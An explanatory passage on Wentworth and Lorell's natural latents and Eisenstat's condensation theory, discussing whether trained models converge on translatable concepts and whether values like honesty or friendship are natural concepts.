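Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation" approaches shared concepts through efficient storage. In outline, a person files what they know in separate notes and labels each note with the observations it helps reconstruct. In an efficient filing system, the notes for any set of observations contain little more information than the observations themselves.

With two observations, the system has one shared note and one private note for each observation. Suppose the notes for X₁ contain exactly as many bits as X₁, and the same is true of X₂ and of both observations together. Then the notes for each observation contain nothing superfluous, so X₁ and X₂ each determine the shared note. The three notes are also independent, because any overlap would waste space. The observations are therefore independent given the shared note. The shared note satisfies both mediation and redundancy,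 so it is an exact natural latent.

The theories differ more when there are many observations. A natural latent has to be common to all of them, while condensation allows a separate note for each group of observations. Condensation can therefore describe a concept that only some observations share, such as the weather in the outdoor photos of an album that also contains indoor ones. Noise affects both theories, and perfect filing is impossible in the example with the unreliable copy.

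### Whether models converge in practice

The theorems describe when translation must be possible, but not whether trained networks will use translatable concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think they often will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between observations, which makes it useful to a system with limited capacity. They also cite practical evidence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they already have most of the relevant concepts. Researchers find many recognisable concepts in neural networks, and developers can successfully merge parts of different networks.

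This evidence is weaker than it looks. Babies and their parents have the same kind of brain and live in the same surroundings. Developers usually merge networks that they fine-tuned from the same model, so the networks began with the same encoding.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, tested for convergence between image models and language models by checking whether both placed the same items close together. The overlap was greater for more capable models, but even the best pairs shared fewer than half of an item's nearest neighbours.

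Two models can give every state the same neighbours and still not preserve a reward. The two greenhouse models differ by a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged, so each state has the same neighbours in both. A proxy defined on the first variable can still be uncorrelated with the true reward, or its exact opposite.

Some evidence also points against convergence. Vakalis's identically designed models differed in which details they kept, and Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks produced the same picture despite very different internal organisation.

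The Othello network is more encouraging, because its variables were easy to translate even though they differed from the ones researchers first looked for. These experiments used small or specialised networks, so they don't show how far the largest models converge.

Whether concepts can be translated also depends on what each model has observed. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on Wentworth and Lorell's work, emphasises that a latent is defined relative to a particular set of observations. Aliens who landed on Earth might not have human concepts at first, but could acquire some of them by observing their surroundings with similar senses. Language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, and have observed the world it describes only indirectly. If a model and a person have no common observations of a tree, the theorem does not guarantee that they share the concept.

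### Concepts that are harder than temperature

Gases, dice and coins are convenient examples, but most people's deepest values are about other things. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for rarely dealing with ideas such as friendship or goodness, and proposes a standard list of test cases. The list starts with an enclosed gas, moves on to balls and then dogs, each in general and as a particular individual, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. It is a plan for testing the theory and has no results yet.

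Readers suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. A system that never sits could still use the concept to predict where people will sit, so whether the concept is natural may depend on whether the system observes people.

Another reader gave the example of honesty, which many plans for safe AI rely on. A person who puts out poisoned bait deceives the ants that carry it home, but few people would call this dishonest, perhaps because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that honesty might make sense only between agents of roughly equal ability, in which case a far more capable system might have no reason to apply the concept to people. Someone else replied that words like "honesty" include a judgement that the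 behaviour is good, so two agents could agree on all the facts about a wartime ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest.

Concepts such as love and humour may likewise depend on how human minds work. An AI system could learn them to predict people, but learning a concept does not make it part of the system's goal.

A concept can also translate perfectly and have nothing to do with what people value. The building's mean temperature is natural over the rooms when the doors are open, so any model that explains what the rooms have in common has to determine it. Suppose the owner keeps a rare violin in one room and cares mainly about whether its wood has cracked. The other rooms contain no information about the crack, so a natural latent over the rooms leaves it out. The crack might be natural over two photographs of the violin, but an engineer would need to know the violin mattered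 before choosing those photographs as the observations.
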